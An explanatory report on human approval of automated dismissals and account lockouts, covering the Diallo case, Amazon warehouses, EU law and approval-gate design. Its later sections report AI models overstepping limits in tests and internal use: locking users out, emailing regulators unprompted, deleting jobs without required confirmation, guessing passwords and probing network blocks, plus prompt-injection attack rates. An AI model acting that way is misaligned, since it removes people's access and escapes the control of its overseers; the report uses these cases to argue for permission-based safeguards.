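# Human final approval for automated dismissal and access removal: how recommendation-only systems work and what they cost

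## What HR and security systems now propose or carry out

Many employers use software to evaluate their workers. Some programs score output or attendance, and others monitor accounts for signs of theft or intrusion. Some of these programs can also dismiss a worker or disable the worker's accounts, credentials or entry badge (access removal). Under a rule of human final approval, neither measure takes effect until a named person, the approver, has recorded their approval. The rule matters to employees and contractors, and perhaps most to drivers and couriers on work platforms, who lose their job when they lose their account.

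The best-known dismissal that no person approved is that of Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in Los Angeles. In March 2017, when he was eight months into a three-year contract, his employer's systems began to treat him as a former worker. He published his account the following year. A much larger company had recently bought the firm, and Diallo's first manager, who had lost his own post in the takeover, was working from home during the changeover. The manager's remaining duties included renewing Diallo's contract in the new system, but he never did. When the recorded end date arrived, the software began the termination and "didn't ask for anybody's opinion or confirmation", as Diallo told the Australian broadcaster ABC for *A robot didn't take Ibrahim's job, but it did fire him* (2018).

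*Sacked by AI, tech worker found humans could do nothing* (iTWire, 2018) describes day by day how Diallo lost his job. The first sign was a voice message at seven in the morning from the recruiter who had placed him. She or he had received an email about Diallo and wanted to know if he was all right. His manager knew of nothing wrong. The next day his card failed at the parking gate and at the office door, and Jira, his team's task tracker, listed him as inactive. His manager could not reactivate the account, so she opened a support ticket. On 10 March the gate supervisor could not print him a temporary pass because the system had flagged his name in red. The director wrote to support and learned that Diallo's employment had ended on 1 March. Soon afterwards (the reports differ on the day) he lost access to every system except his Linux machine, and two security guards, acting on an emailed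 order, walked him out of the building.

In the BBC's *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018), Diallo describes a chain of orders, each triggered by the completion of the last. The order to disable his key card included no way to re-enable it. Once the card was disabled, the software emailed security about a recently dismissed employee, and any later scan of the card counted as a red flag. Further orders closed his Windows account, his Jira account and so on, through hundreds of emails to the people who controlled different parts of his access.

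Guards, support staff and a gate supervisor each carried out a small part of the dismissal. They treated the entry "terminated" as settled because their instructions gave them no reason to question it. Diallo's manager and director had authority over his job but no control over the process, and for three weeks they could not find out what had started it. The company let the process finish, then rehired him as a new employee. He received no pay for the three weeks. His colleagues had grown distant, and he took the next job that came along.

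The account comes from Diallo alone, and neither the BBC nor iTWire names the company or gives its side. The software was not AI, and *This man was fired by a computer*, an article in The Conversation, blames that absence, because the software had no knowledge of the situation and only ran its steps after a human mistake. That seems right about the software, but it matters less for the remedy. A more capable program might have noticed that a supposedly departed man kept turning up for work, but if it made some other mistake, his director would have been just as unable to stop it.

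### HR software: from a score to a dismissal

The HR software covered here calculates a score from records such as item scans, clock-ins, leave entries or customer ratings. When a worker's score crosses a threshold, the software may produce a note to the manager, a formal warning or a dismissal notice. Two products can calculate the same score and differ only in whether a person must approve the notice before it is sent.

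In September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that hears complaints of unfair labour practices, that the company's warehouse system generated productivity warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, about 300 full-time workers at the Baltimore site, around a tenth of its workforce, lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reported that the company later called it "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminates employees, and said its outside lawyer had been wrong. Nobody outside Amazon can settle which account was accurate. According to CBS News, Amazon said in its defence that managers can intervene, but this gives them less control than requiring their approval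 for every dismissal.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how managers intervene on the warehouse floor, based on interviews with 16 workers from 16 Amazon warehouses in twelve US states. Each worker scans a badge at the start of a shift and then scans items all day. The software calculates an hourly rate from the scans and records any gap of more than a few minutes as "time off task". A manager then asks the worker what happened, and either accepts the explanation and clears the record or gives a warning. One worker said that more than two hours of recorded time off task meant instant termination.

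Workers told Cheon and Erickson about gaps in their recorded work that were not caused by idleness: scanners logged them out mid-task, conveyor lines stopped, and the system entered an hour of work as a break. The worker with the wrongly recorded break said it had no consequences because they were on decent terms with management; others might not have been so lucky. Managers could also edit the records, and some workers believed that they did so to improve their own figures. These accounts show that the quality of the human check depended a good deal on who was doing it. However, the group was small, was recruited through online forums and included no managers, so the accounts cannot show how often a wrong entry leads to a dismissal.

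Karen Weise, a *New York Times* reporter, said in Marketplace's *How HR mishaps left Amazon workers underpaid and out of jobs* (2021) that Amazon workers on approved leave had lost their jobs because records showed them as having abandoned their posts. Amazon managed leave through a patchwork of programs that often did not exchange data, according to *Times* reporting relayed by SHRM, the American association of HR professionals. As in Diallo's case, someone fails to enter a fact in one program, and another program processes the missing entry as if it were a fact about the worker.

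### Security software and the identity system

Security software achieves a similar result through the identity system, which holds an organisation's accounts and permissions and can switch them off. When a worker logs in to email or opens a shared folder, the identity system checks that the account exists and has permission. Disabling the account there immediately removes the worker's access to everything that depends on it. Many organisations link the identity system to their HR records, so that entering a leaving date closes the worker's accounts. This improves security, because intruders can easily get in through forgotten accounts of former staff. But the link also passes an HR error straight on to every door and login, and something like this seems to have happened to Diallo.

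Monitoring programs provide the other trigger. They build a profile of each account's normal use and look for departures from it, such as a login from a new country, work at three in the morning or the copying of thousands of files. Each departure adds to a risk score. When the score passes a threshold, the program may alert an analyst or instruct the identity system to disable the account and end its open sessions, depending on how the organisation has configured it. Organisations choose the automatic setting because someone copying files can finish in minutes.

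A security flag does not always mean the worker did something wrong. Someone may have stolen the worker's password, in which case blocking the account protects both the worker and the employer. An account is also easier to restore than a job. But a locked-out worker cannot work, and often cannot reach the messages and files that would explain the unusual login.

For an ordinary employee, dismissal and access removal are separate acts. An employer can block the account while the contract continues, and the employee may still have a claim to wages. Diallo, a contractor, had less protection and lost three weeks' income because of a clerical omission. On a work platform, removing access amounts to dismissal. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) describes Uber as an early and much-studied example of a firm whose software assigns tasks, sets prices and scores performance.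 Uber drivers receive work only through an account, so they lose both the work and the income when the platform closes it (deactivation), whether or not anybody has ended a contract. The reason may be a low rating, which an ordinary firm would treat as an HR matter, or suspected account fraud, which it would treat as a security matter.

A rule that requires a human decision for "dismissal" but leaves "account security" to the software would miss much of what happens to platform workers. Legislators do not always close that gap. California's SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems for firing and discipline, but it lost its protections for gig workers before it was signed, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

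### How common the tools are

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* has the most solid figures. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, asked over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90 percent of managers said their firms used at least one, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan.

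Those numbers are less dramatic than they sound because the definition is very broad. It includes programs that draw up the weekly schedule and programs that collect data on workers without processing it, whether or not they use AI. For evaluation tools alone, adoption stays at 90 percent in the United States but falls to 35 percent in the European countries and 11 percent in Japan. The listed tool closest to dismissal is one to "sanction poor work performance", which 14 percent of managers across all six countries reported, compared with 23 percent for a tool that rewards good performance. A sanction might be a lost bonus or a bad shift. The OECD did not list dismissal separately, include security software, or distinguish tools that propose a sanction from tools that impose one. It remains unknown how many firms run software that can dismiss a worker without human involvement.

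Managers mostly like these tools. In the full write-up of the survey, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), they report that the tools often improve both their decisions and their own job satisfaction. Any design that slows the software down takes away some of this benefit.

Newer figures on dismissal itself come from companies in the résumé business, which commission polls partly for publicity. *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports a July 2026 ResumeTemplates.com poll of 1,000 US managers. Of these, 59 percent said they use AI to help decide layoffs, 58 percent said they use it to help decide firings, and 43 percent said they had at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision with no human review. The title overstates the result, because the poll included only managers at companies with more than 500 employees who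 already used AI for decisions about their own staff. HR Dive, a trade publication, repeated the numbers but mentioned only that the respondents used AI at work.

A poll from the year before needs the same discount. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports that 64 percent used AI for terminations, but this counts only managers who already relied on AI for staff decisions. They made up about 60 percent of the 1,342 respondents, so the share of all respondents is a little under four in ten. The law firm Proskauer, in *Survey of Managers Highlights The Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), introduced the results with "if a recent survey is to be believed", which is about the right level of caution. The firm also made the useful inference that managers may be using AI for such decisions more than their employers realise. If so, part of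 the practice lies outside the official HR system, and controls in that system cannot prevent it.

None of this gives a trustworthy rate, but the polls make it hard to deny that AI plays some part in who loses a job. ITPro reports that current and former Meta employees have sued the company over a large round of layoffs. Their lawsuit makes the still untested allegation that Meta used activity monitoring and algorithmic rankings to select people, and that this disadvantaged those on leave.

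### False alarms and base rates

A false alarm is a flag on a person who has done nothing to justify it. The proportion of flags that are false alarms depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of real offenders among the people monitored. When offenders are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

In a hypothetical company of 20,000 staff, 20 are stealing data. The company's detector catches 90 percent of the thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

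- Real offenders flagged: 90 percent of 20, which is 18.
- Innocent people flagged: 1 percent of 19,980, which is about 200.
- Flags in total: about 218, of which 18, or roughly 8 percent, are right.

If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of offenders the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, then the share of flags that are right is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Here that is 0.0009 / 0.01089, or 8 percent. A flagged worker is therefore about 8 percent likely to be guilty, roughly one-eleventh of the 90 percent that people might wrongly infer from "catches 90 percent".

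The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Nearly half the flags would be right if the rate of wrong flags fell to a tenth of a percent, or if the detector stayed the same but the company had 200 thieves instead of 20. The example is therefore a poor guide to productivity scoring, where falling short of the target may be quite common, as it evidently was in Baltimore. The problem there is more often a wrong record, such as the stopped conveyor or the missing leave entry. The 8 percent figure applies to searches for rare and serious misconduct, where the case for acting instantly is also strongest. Software that disabled an account on every flag would lock out about 200 innocent people to stop 18 thieves, and would miss the other two.

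A recommendation-only system can propose dismissing a worker or removing their access, but it has no technical power to do either. It sends each proposal to the approver with an evidence file containing the data, the reasons, and whatever counts in the worker's favour. The measure takes effect only if the approver gives final approval.

Requiring human approval causes delay, because the 18 thieves keep their access while the approver works through 218 files. It also blurs responsibility. After a wrong dismissal, the approver can blame the software's recommendation, and the people who built or bought the software can blame the approver for signing. In the OECD survey, the most common complaint among managers whose firms use algorithmic management, raised by 28 percent, was that it was unclear who is accountable when a decision turns out to be wrong.

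## When a recommendation counts as a decision

An HR program's output is a recommendation only if the worker keeps their job until a manager approves the dismissal. Suppose the program selects a warehouse worker for dismissal on a Monday, and the manager who should review the case is away for a month. If the worker has lost their job by the time the manager returns, the program made a decision, even if the screen labelled it a "recommended action".

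An output counts as a recommendation if a worker's job and access stay as they are until a person acts on it, and as a decision if they change unless a person steps in. This distinction doesn't depend on how capable the software is, how it words its messages, or what the manager was thinking.

### Approval gates and veto windows

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make the same distinction in causal terms. They complain that people use "human in the loop" for very different roles, including that of a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They would reserve the phrase for a person whose contribution is necessary for the process to produce any decision. In their terms, a person is merely "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them.

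Baum and Laux call the in-the-loop position a gate and the on-the-loop position a switch. At an approval gate, the measure takes effect only after a person approves it. A switch can be a veto window, in which the measure takes effect unless a person rejects it in time.

Engineers described both arrangements long ago. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published an influential ten-level scale of automation, which for a dismissal runs roughly as follows:

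1. The software gives no help.
2. It lists every option.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the manager approves.
6. It gives the manager a limited time to veto, then carries out the suggestion.
7. It dismisses the worker, then tells the manager.
8. It tells the manager only if asked.
9. It tells the manager only if its own rules call for that.
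10. It acts without regard to the manager.

Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, although it looks no bigger than the step from 4 to 5 on a scale that ranks levels by how much authority the machine has. At level 5 the dismissal cannot happen without the manager's approval, while at level 6 it happens unless the manager prevents it. In a real product, a single setting may determine which of the two applies.

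That setting affects how many wrong recommendations take effect. Let *r* be the share of cases the manager answers in time, and *c* the share of wrong recommendations the manager catches among those cases. At an approval gate, a wrong recommendation takes effect only if the manager answers in time and misses the error, which happens for *r*(1 − *c*) of wrong recommendations. With a veto window, it also takes effect when the manager doesn't answer in time, so the share rises to 1 − *rc*. The difference is 1 − *r*, the share of cases the manager doesn't answer in time.

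The hypothetical company's detector flagged about 200 innocent people and 18 thieves. If reviewers answer 80 percent of cases and catch 70 percent of the errors they look at, an approval gate would result in 48 wrongful lockouts and a veto window in 88, because under a veto window people are locked out when nobody answers. Under the approval gate, about four of the thieves would keep their access because nobody answered their cases.

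This assumes that people review equally well under both arrangements, and Baum and Laux give a reason to doubt it. They define a mandatory sign-off as a gate even if the approver clicks "approve" on everything. They think a well-prepared overseer with a veto may protect people better than that, and the algebra supports this. Reviewers at a gate who answer every case but catch only a tenth of the errors would let 180 innocent people be locked out, compared with 56 for reviewers with a veto who answer 90 percent of cases and catch 80 percent of the errors in them.

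Such attentive veto-holders may be hard to find, since Baum and Laux also point out that the role demands constant vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part. The gate's advantage is narrower but more dependable. It protects the worker when the approver is ill, overloaded or on holiday, but not when the approver signs off without reading the file.

For the individual, it also matters whether someone can intervene before a dismissal or access removal takes effect, however long the review takes. A batch of dismissals that waits for a Friday review meets this condition, but an appeal that a driver can lodge only after losing the account does not, even if a person answers it within the hour. Companies can also point to a committee that sets the dismissal threshold or an auditor who reads the logs each month. Baum and Laux classify both as corrective, but neither can stop a particular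 dismissal, because the committee acts before the case exists and the auditor acts after it has closed.

### "The software only recommends"

Employers and vendors have an obvious reply to all this, which is that the software only recommends, a person acts, and so the software decides nothing. The argument has four premises:

1. The software issues a recommendation and has no other effect.
2. The measure takes effect only if a person acts.
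3. Whoever performs that act makes the decision.
4. If the person makes the decision, the software does not make one.

The argument that a recommendation is not a decision assumes that the software has no other effect and that the measure really waits for a person. Both are questions of fact. The argument fails if the person has only a veto window, because the measure then goes ahead unless someone stops it. An approval gate does make the measure wait, so the dispute moves to whether the person's approval is a real decision.

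Someone who carries out an action has also decided on it only if they could have refused and knew enough to tell when refusal was right. Without the guards who walked him out, Ibrahim Diallo might have stayed at his desk, but nobody would say that they decided to end his contract. They had no authority to refuse the order and no information that would have given them a reason to. An approver who has to sign, or who sees only a name and a score, is in much the same position.

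Some approvers meet that condition. Baum and Laux describe a judge who weighs a risk score alongside independent legal reasoning and knowledge of the case, so it would be odd to say that the score decided the sentence. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, collects warnings about others who "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do more. He adds that they may follow the computer's advice partly to reduce their own responsibility. Both kinds of approver can use the same software, so its maker cannot truthfully promise that it "only supports" decisions.

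A measure can have more than one decision behind it, contrary to what the last premise assumes. One organisation can effectively decide the matter before another announces the result, as in a case before the EU's highest court in 2023.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and losing a job is a clear example.

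According to European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it*, Article 22 of the GDPR is a general prohibition with three exceptions. A company may leave such a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An employer who can show that a person made the decision doesn't need an exception, because the prohibition doesn't apply. Employers in Europe therefore have reason to argue that their software only recommends.

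A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and received only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it only sent information to its business partners, and that they made the actual decisions.

The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges also feared a gap in protection. If the lender's decision were the only one, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

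The Court's definition of a decision is broader than the causal one. Under the causal definition, SCHUFA's score would be a recommendation, because no refusal went out until the bank acted. The Court looked at how far the bank's action depended on the score. Baum and Laux mention the case in a footnote and treat the legal question as separate from theirs, which seems right. An employer has to answer both questions. Without an approval gate, its software makes the decision even under the causal definition, but adding a gate does not take the employer outside Article 22 if the approver almost always follows the score.

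How far the judgment applies to HR is less clear. An employer that buys scores from a vendor closely resembles the bank. An employer that calculates its own scores already has the information needed to explain them, so the concern about a gap is weaker, although its managers may still draw strongly on the scores. The Court also did not set a rate of agreement above which a human approver no longer counts as making the decision. A high rate may only mean that the recommendations are good. But if only 8 percent of flags are right, as in the hypothetical company, an approver who agreed with nearly all of them would be hard to defend.

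In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what a person affected by an automated decision can demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone was not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests of both sides. A worker whose score amounts to a decision could use the same right to find out which records had counted against them.

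### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn the article from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also objects to a looser test of necessity, under which a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The law firm Arendt, which is not campaigning on the issue, describes the contract rule in much the same way in *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*.

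The EU's data protection regulators, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), also asked for the changes to be clarified in a joint opinion of February 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, as the Court of Justice had interpreted it.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, moved towards the regulators on this point. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council compromise that appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22. The Council's *Explanatory Note* (2026) describes a second compromise, from April, as preserving the prohibition with limited exemptions. However, much of the Commission's looser necessity test remains in recital 38, one of the explanatory passages that guide how courts read the law. Under that recital, using software can count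 as necessary even if the decision could be made another way.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament begin once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Reaching one may take a while. Two committees share responsibility for the file, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking*. The April note therefore shows the direction of the Council's thinking, but the final law may well differ.

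This dispute is mainly about when a company may leave a decision to software. It does not settle what counts as a decision, so the reasoning in SCHUFA would still matter. But an employer that lost the argument that its software was "only recommending" could more easily argue that it was allowed to automate the decision.

Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested this for the European Trade Union Institute by applying the proposed changes to older workplace cases. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, summarises their findings. In one case, four drivers challenged Uber for closing their accounts after fraud flags, and a court found in 2023 that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of them. The researchers argue that under the proposed wording, Uber could reply that automated fraud detection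 was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if a person could have done the job. The exercise is hypothetical, and a trade union institute has an interest in the outcome, but the inference follows closely from the wording.

### A termination that a supervisor can override

According to Amazon's lawyer, supervisors could override a termination in the warehouse system that became public in 2019, but did not have to approve it. If that is correct, the system was a fairly clear veto window, because a notice would have gone out unless a supervisor stopped it. If Amazon's later denial is accurate, someone had to approve each notice, and the system had a gate. Knowing what happened to notices that nobody acted on would settle which account is right.

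The answer can also differ between steps of one process. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car whose driver must confirm each lane change, can override the route, and has no time to intervene in emergency braking. In Cheon and Erickson's warehouse interviews, managers could excuse a gap in the scans, but one worker described instant termination past a fixed limit. A company could truthfully say that managers review idle time and still dismiss people without any manager's agreement. The question of what happens when a manager doesn't respond therefore has to be asked about the dismissal itself.

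### Access reviews that nobody answers

Microsoft Entra ID is a widely used identity system. It includes access reviews, in which managers, group owners or the users themselves confirm at intervals who still needs a particular group or application. Reviewers often ignore such requests, so the administrator chooses in advance what happens to the unanswered cases (the default on silence). Microsoft's documentation as of 2025 listed four options:

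| Setting | What happens if the reviewer does not respond | Arrangement for removing access |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The user keeps access | Approval gate |
| Remove access | The user loses access | Veto window |
| Approve access | The user keeps access | Approval gate |
| Take recommendations | The software's recommendation applies | Veto window for anyone it recommends removing |

A separate setting controls whether the results take effect automatically when the review ends or only after an administrator applies them. Requiring an administrator to apply them creates a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, whatever the default. But an administrator who applies several hundred results at once has probably not considered any of the people in them.

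The recommendations depend heavily on whether the user has signed in during the previous 30 days. This works well for forgotten accounts, but under "take recommendations" someone six weeks into parental leave could lose access because they hadn't signed in and their manager was too busy to respond.

Removal by default can still be reasonable, because old permissions are a security risk and an administrator can usually restore access to a shared folder in minutes. It becomes a problem when the same setting also controls the account a contractor needs in order to work at all, which the administrator may not have considered when choosing it for folders.

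### The people a manager never looks at

Rankings are harder to classify because they can shape the outcome without recommending any action. Suppose the software ranks 2,000 workers by risk of misconduct, and a manager investigates those at the top and personally approves each dismissal. The ranking still determines who is investigated, and nobody approves that selection.

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, is about Article 22 and profiling in several stages. They point out that an automated early stage can rule out outcomes before any person is involved, and that focusing on the final step can distract from the stages where the important sorting happens. It may not be clear which stage contains "the decision". They doubt that courts and regulators will find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic systems.

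Even an approver who makes no mistakes cannot correct a bias in which workers the software flags. Suppose the 2,000 workers are split evenly between a day shift and a night shift, and 10 percent of each shift has broken a rule. The software flags 200 night workers and 50 day workers, and within each shift its flags are no better than chance. The manager investigates all 250 and judges every case correctly, so 20 night workers and 5 day workers lose their jobs. All 25 broke the rule, but rule-breakers on the night shift were four times as likely to be dismissed as those on the day shift, and no individual worker's evidence file would show this.

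The skew can then reinforce itself. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives policing as an example. If officers concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, their records over-represent those neighbourhoods, and a model trained on the records learns to send officers back there. The company's files would likewise contain four night-shift offenders for every day-shift offender. Checking some workers at random, whatever their rank, would expose the error, because the rate of offending in that sample would be the same on both shifts.

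Some systems withhold their prediction when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, leaving a person to judge the case alone. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studies such systems for consumer credit and for predicting reoffending. It warns that they split people into two tracks, and that groups with thin or patchy data will more often end up in the slower, human-only track.

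An employer could set up a harsher system in which the software dismisses people when it is confident and passes only the doubtful cases to a manager. Binns and Veale also anticipated this problem, noting that a process can have adequate human input in general while some of the people subject to it get none. The employer could report thousands of careful human reviews even though nobody had reviewed the cases in which the software was most confident.

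Contract renewals need special care because a contract can end without anyone dismissing the worker. If a program ranks 50 contractors and proposes the top 40 for renewal, a manager may read those 40 files closely and sign them while the other ten contracts expire. Those ten people lose their work because the program ranked them below the cutoff, although it never recommended ending their contracts and the manager never approved it. Diallo lost his job in a similar way, when nobody renewed his contract. If the rule is that a person must approve the loss of a job, letting a contract lapse because of a ranking needs approval too.

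### Three questions to ask about a product

The phrase "human in the loop" in a brochure settles none of this. A buyer, a works council or a worker's lawyer can get further by asking about one specific measure, such as closing an account:

- Who can stop it? The answer should be a named role that hears of the case before the measure takes effect and has authority to refuse. If nobody fits, the software decides alone.
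- Who must start it? If the measure cannot begin without a particular person's approval, there is an approval gate. If people can only object, there is at most a veto window.
- What happens if nobody answers? The worker should keep both the job and the access. A deadline after which the measure proceeds turns the arrangement into a veto window, whatever the vendor calls it.

The best question to begin with is what happens when reviewers don't respond, because the buyer can test this without relying on the vendor's description. The buyer can create a dummy worker, have the software flag it, tell the reviewers to ignore the request, and try to log in as that worker after the deadline. The test is worth repeating with a contract that is about to expire and with a worker the ranking leaves out.

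A product can pass the test and still leave its buyer legally exposed under SCHUFA, because the test shows who has the power to act but not how strongly they rely on the score. To assess that reliance, the buyer needs records of how often approvers refuse a recommendation and what they looked at before they agreed to one.

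## How to build a system that can only recommend

To build a dependable approval gate, an employer can split the work between two programs. The recommending service reads records and writes proposals, and has no other powers. The acting service can end a contract in the HR system and disable accounts in the identity system, but it runs only when it receives a valid approval. Between the two, each case passes through a fixed set of states:

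| State | What must happen before the case enters it |
|---|---|
| Flagged | The recommending service names one person, one proposed measure and one reason |
| Evidence file assembled | Every required record system has answered, and the worker has replied or has had reasonable time to reply |
| Assigned | The case has a named approver who has authority to refuse |
| Approved | The approver signs for this measure on this version of the file |
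| Refused | The approver records a refusal and the reason, and the case closes |
| Returned | The approver asks for more evidence, and the case goes back to assembly |
| Carried out | The acting service has verified the approval and performed the measure |
| Checked afterwards | Someone who took no part in the case has compared the result with the approval |

Time alone can close a case, but it can never move one closer to dismissal. The strictest rule governs the step from "approved" to "carried out", because that is where a mistake reaches the worker. Before doing anything, the acting service runs a check along these lines:

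```
to carry out case C, given approval A:
    stop unless A has a valid signature from C's assigned approver
    stop unless A names the same person and measure as C
    stop unless A names the current version of C's evidence file
    stop if A has expired
    stop if the service has already used A
    stop if C needs two approvers and A has one signature
    perform the measure, mark A as used, write both to the log
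```

Whenever the check fails, the worker's job and access stay as they are and the case goes back to the approver.

### Why the limit has to lie in permissions

If an employer gives an AI model an administrator's login to the identity system, the model can disable accounts without a manager's confirmation, even if the employer has told it not to. Whether it does depends on how it applies that instruction in situations the employer may not have foreseen. If the login is read-only, the identity system rejects any command to disable an account, however the model interprets its instructions.

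AI developers' own tests give good reasons to prefer the second arrangement. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety report that accompanied the model) describes scenarios in which the model's users were committing egregious wrongdoing, and the model had access to a command line and was told something like "take initiative" or "act boldly". It frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and mass-emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one scenario at a simulated pharmaceutical company, it found evidence of falsified trial data and emailed regulators and a news outlet before the simulated user could intervene.

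This doesn't show that an HR assistant would lock people out in ordinary use. The scenarios were fictional and the prompts encouraged bold action. Anthropic also searched 414 transcripts of automated tests for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for, and counted 58 cases for Opus 4, against 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. That count covers far more than lockouts, and the tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's warning that such interventions could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information is more useful to an employer, because HR records are often both.

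Newer models do better on some of these measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, introduced a score for "approval-gate bypass", in which the model takes an action that requires human approval without getting it. Opus 5 was best or within noise of the best among the four models compared, both on this score and on unprompted whistleblowing. Reckless use of tools also fell significantly. However, Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and slightly more often than another model, Mythos 5.

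A model can read a written rule and still break it. In one test, Opus 5 was given a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn, and that earlier approvals did not count as standing permission. The model quoted the reminder in its private reasoning, concluded that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough authorisation, and deleted 120 computing jobs without asking. If the jobs had been contractor accounts, it would have locked out 120 of them without the confirmation the employer's rule required.

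Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Opus 5 allows a rough comparison between rules and barriers. One version of the model had clear instructions not to fetch web pages through the command line, but did it anyway after settling on a narrow reading of the rule. Another version tried to get around a network block and failed because the block didn't have the kind of gap it tried to use. Barriers can also fail. In a third incident, after an accidental logout, the model guessed common passwords and then got in by another route that someone had left open. Anthropic put attempts to circumvent restrictions at fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, but a large employer's software might process a great many cases.

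A model can also break a rule through a misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. According to a Russian press account of the report, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, repeatedly sent a form despite instructions to stop before the final confirmation, because it expected another screen to follow. An HR assistant could similarly press "confirm dismissal" expecting the manager's screen to come next.

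Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the company moved some tests offline, heavily restricted what the model could do with some of its internet tools, and built software to detect and block such behaviour. This response is still instructive because it did not rely on better wording.

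Instructions may soon be good enough to prevent honest mistakes, given how fast the scores improve, but an attacker can also hide instructions in a document that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. A colleague with a grudge could put such text in an email that ends up in the evidence file. By Anthropic's figures, on a benchmark of these attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2 percent chance of success against Opus 5 and a 16.5 percent chance against the most robust model from any other developer. A read-only login protects the worker against both these attacks and ordinary programming errors, and the employer keeps all of the software's analysis.

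Limiting the recommending service to read-only access to the identity system is not enough if the service can lock people out another way. Where an employer has linked its accounts to its HR records, a service that can enter a leaving date can lock someone out. Even permission to send email can be enough, since the guards who walked Ibrahim Diallo out were acting on an emailed order. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a study of how AI agents ask for approval, points out that approval cannot stop effects that the system's policy already allows. The recommending service should therefore be able to write only to the queue of cases, and no other program should treat entries in that queue as orders.

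An employer can test whether the system can only recommend by logging in with the recommending service's credentials and checking that attempts to disable a dummy worker's account, enter a leaving date and email the guards all fail.

### What the approver signs

A click on "approve" is weak evidence of what someone approved. The screen might show a request to remove one worker's access to a shared folder while the command behind it closes all of that worker's accounts. Pollishetty and Cargill's reference design prevents this mismatch with a gateway, a separate program that the AI agent cannot reach. The gateway stores the exact request and draws the approval screen from it. The approver's phone signs a digest of the request, a short code that changes if anyone alters the request. The gateway then carries out only the stored request.

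The signature should be the approver's own. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI agents securely, marks each action that a human has specifically approved and attaches the approver's signature over that action. A counter that only increases helps stop anyone from reusing an old approval. Approvers can sign with the technology behind passkeys, the logins that people confirm with a fingerprint or PIN. Employers may not need to issue separate phones, because in Pollishetty and Cargill's experiments a second device added no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation screen on the same machine.

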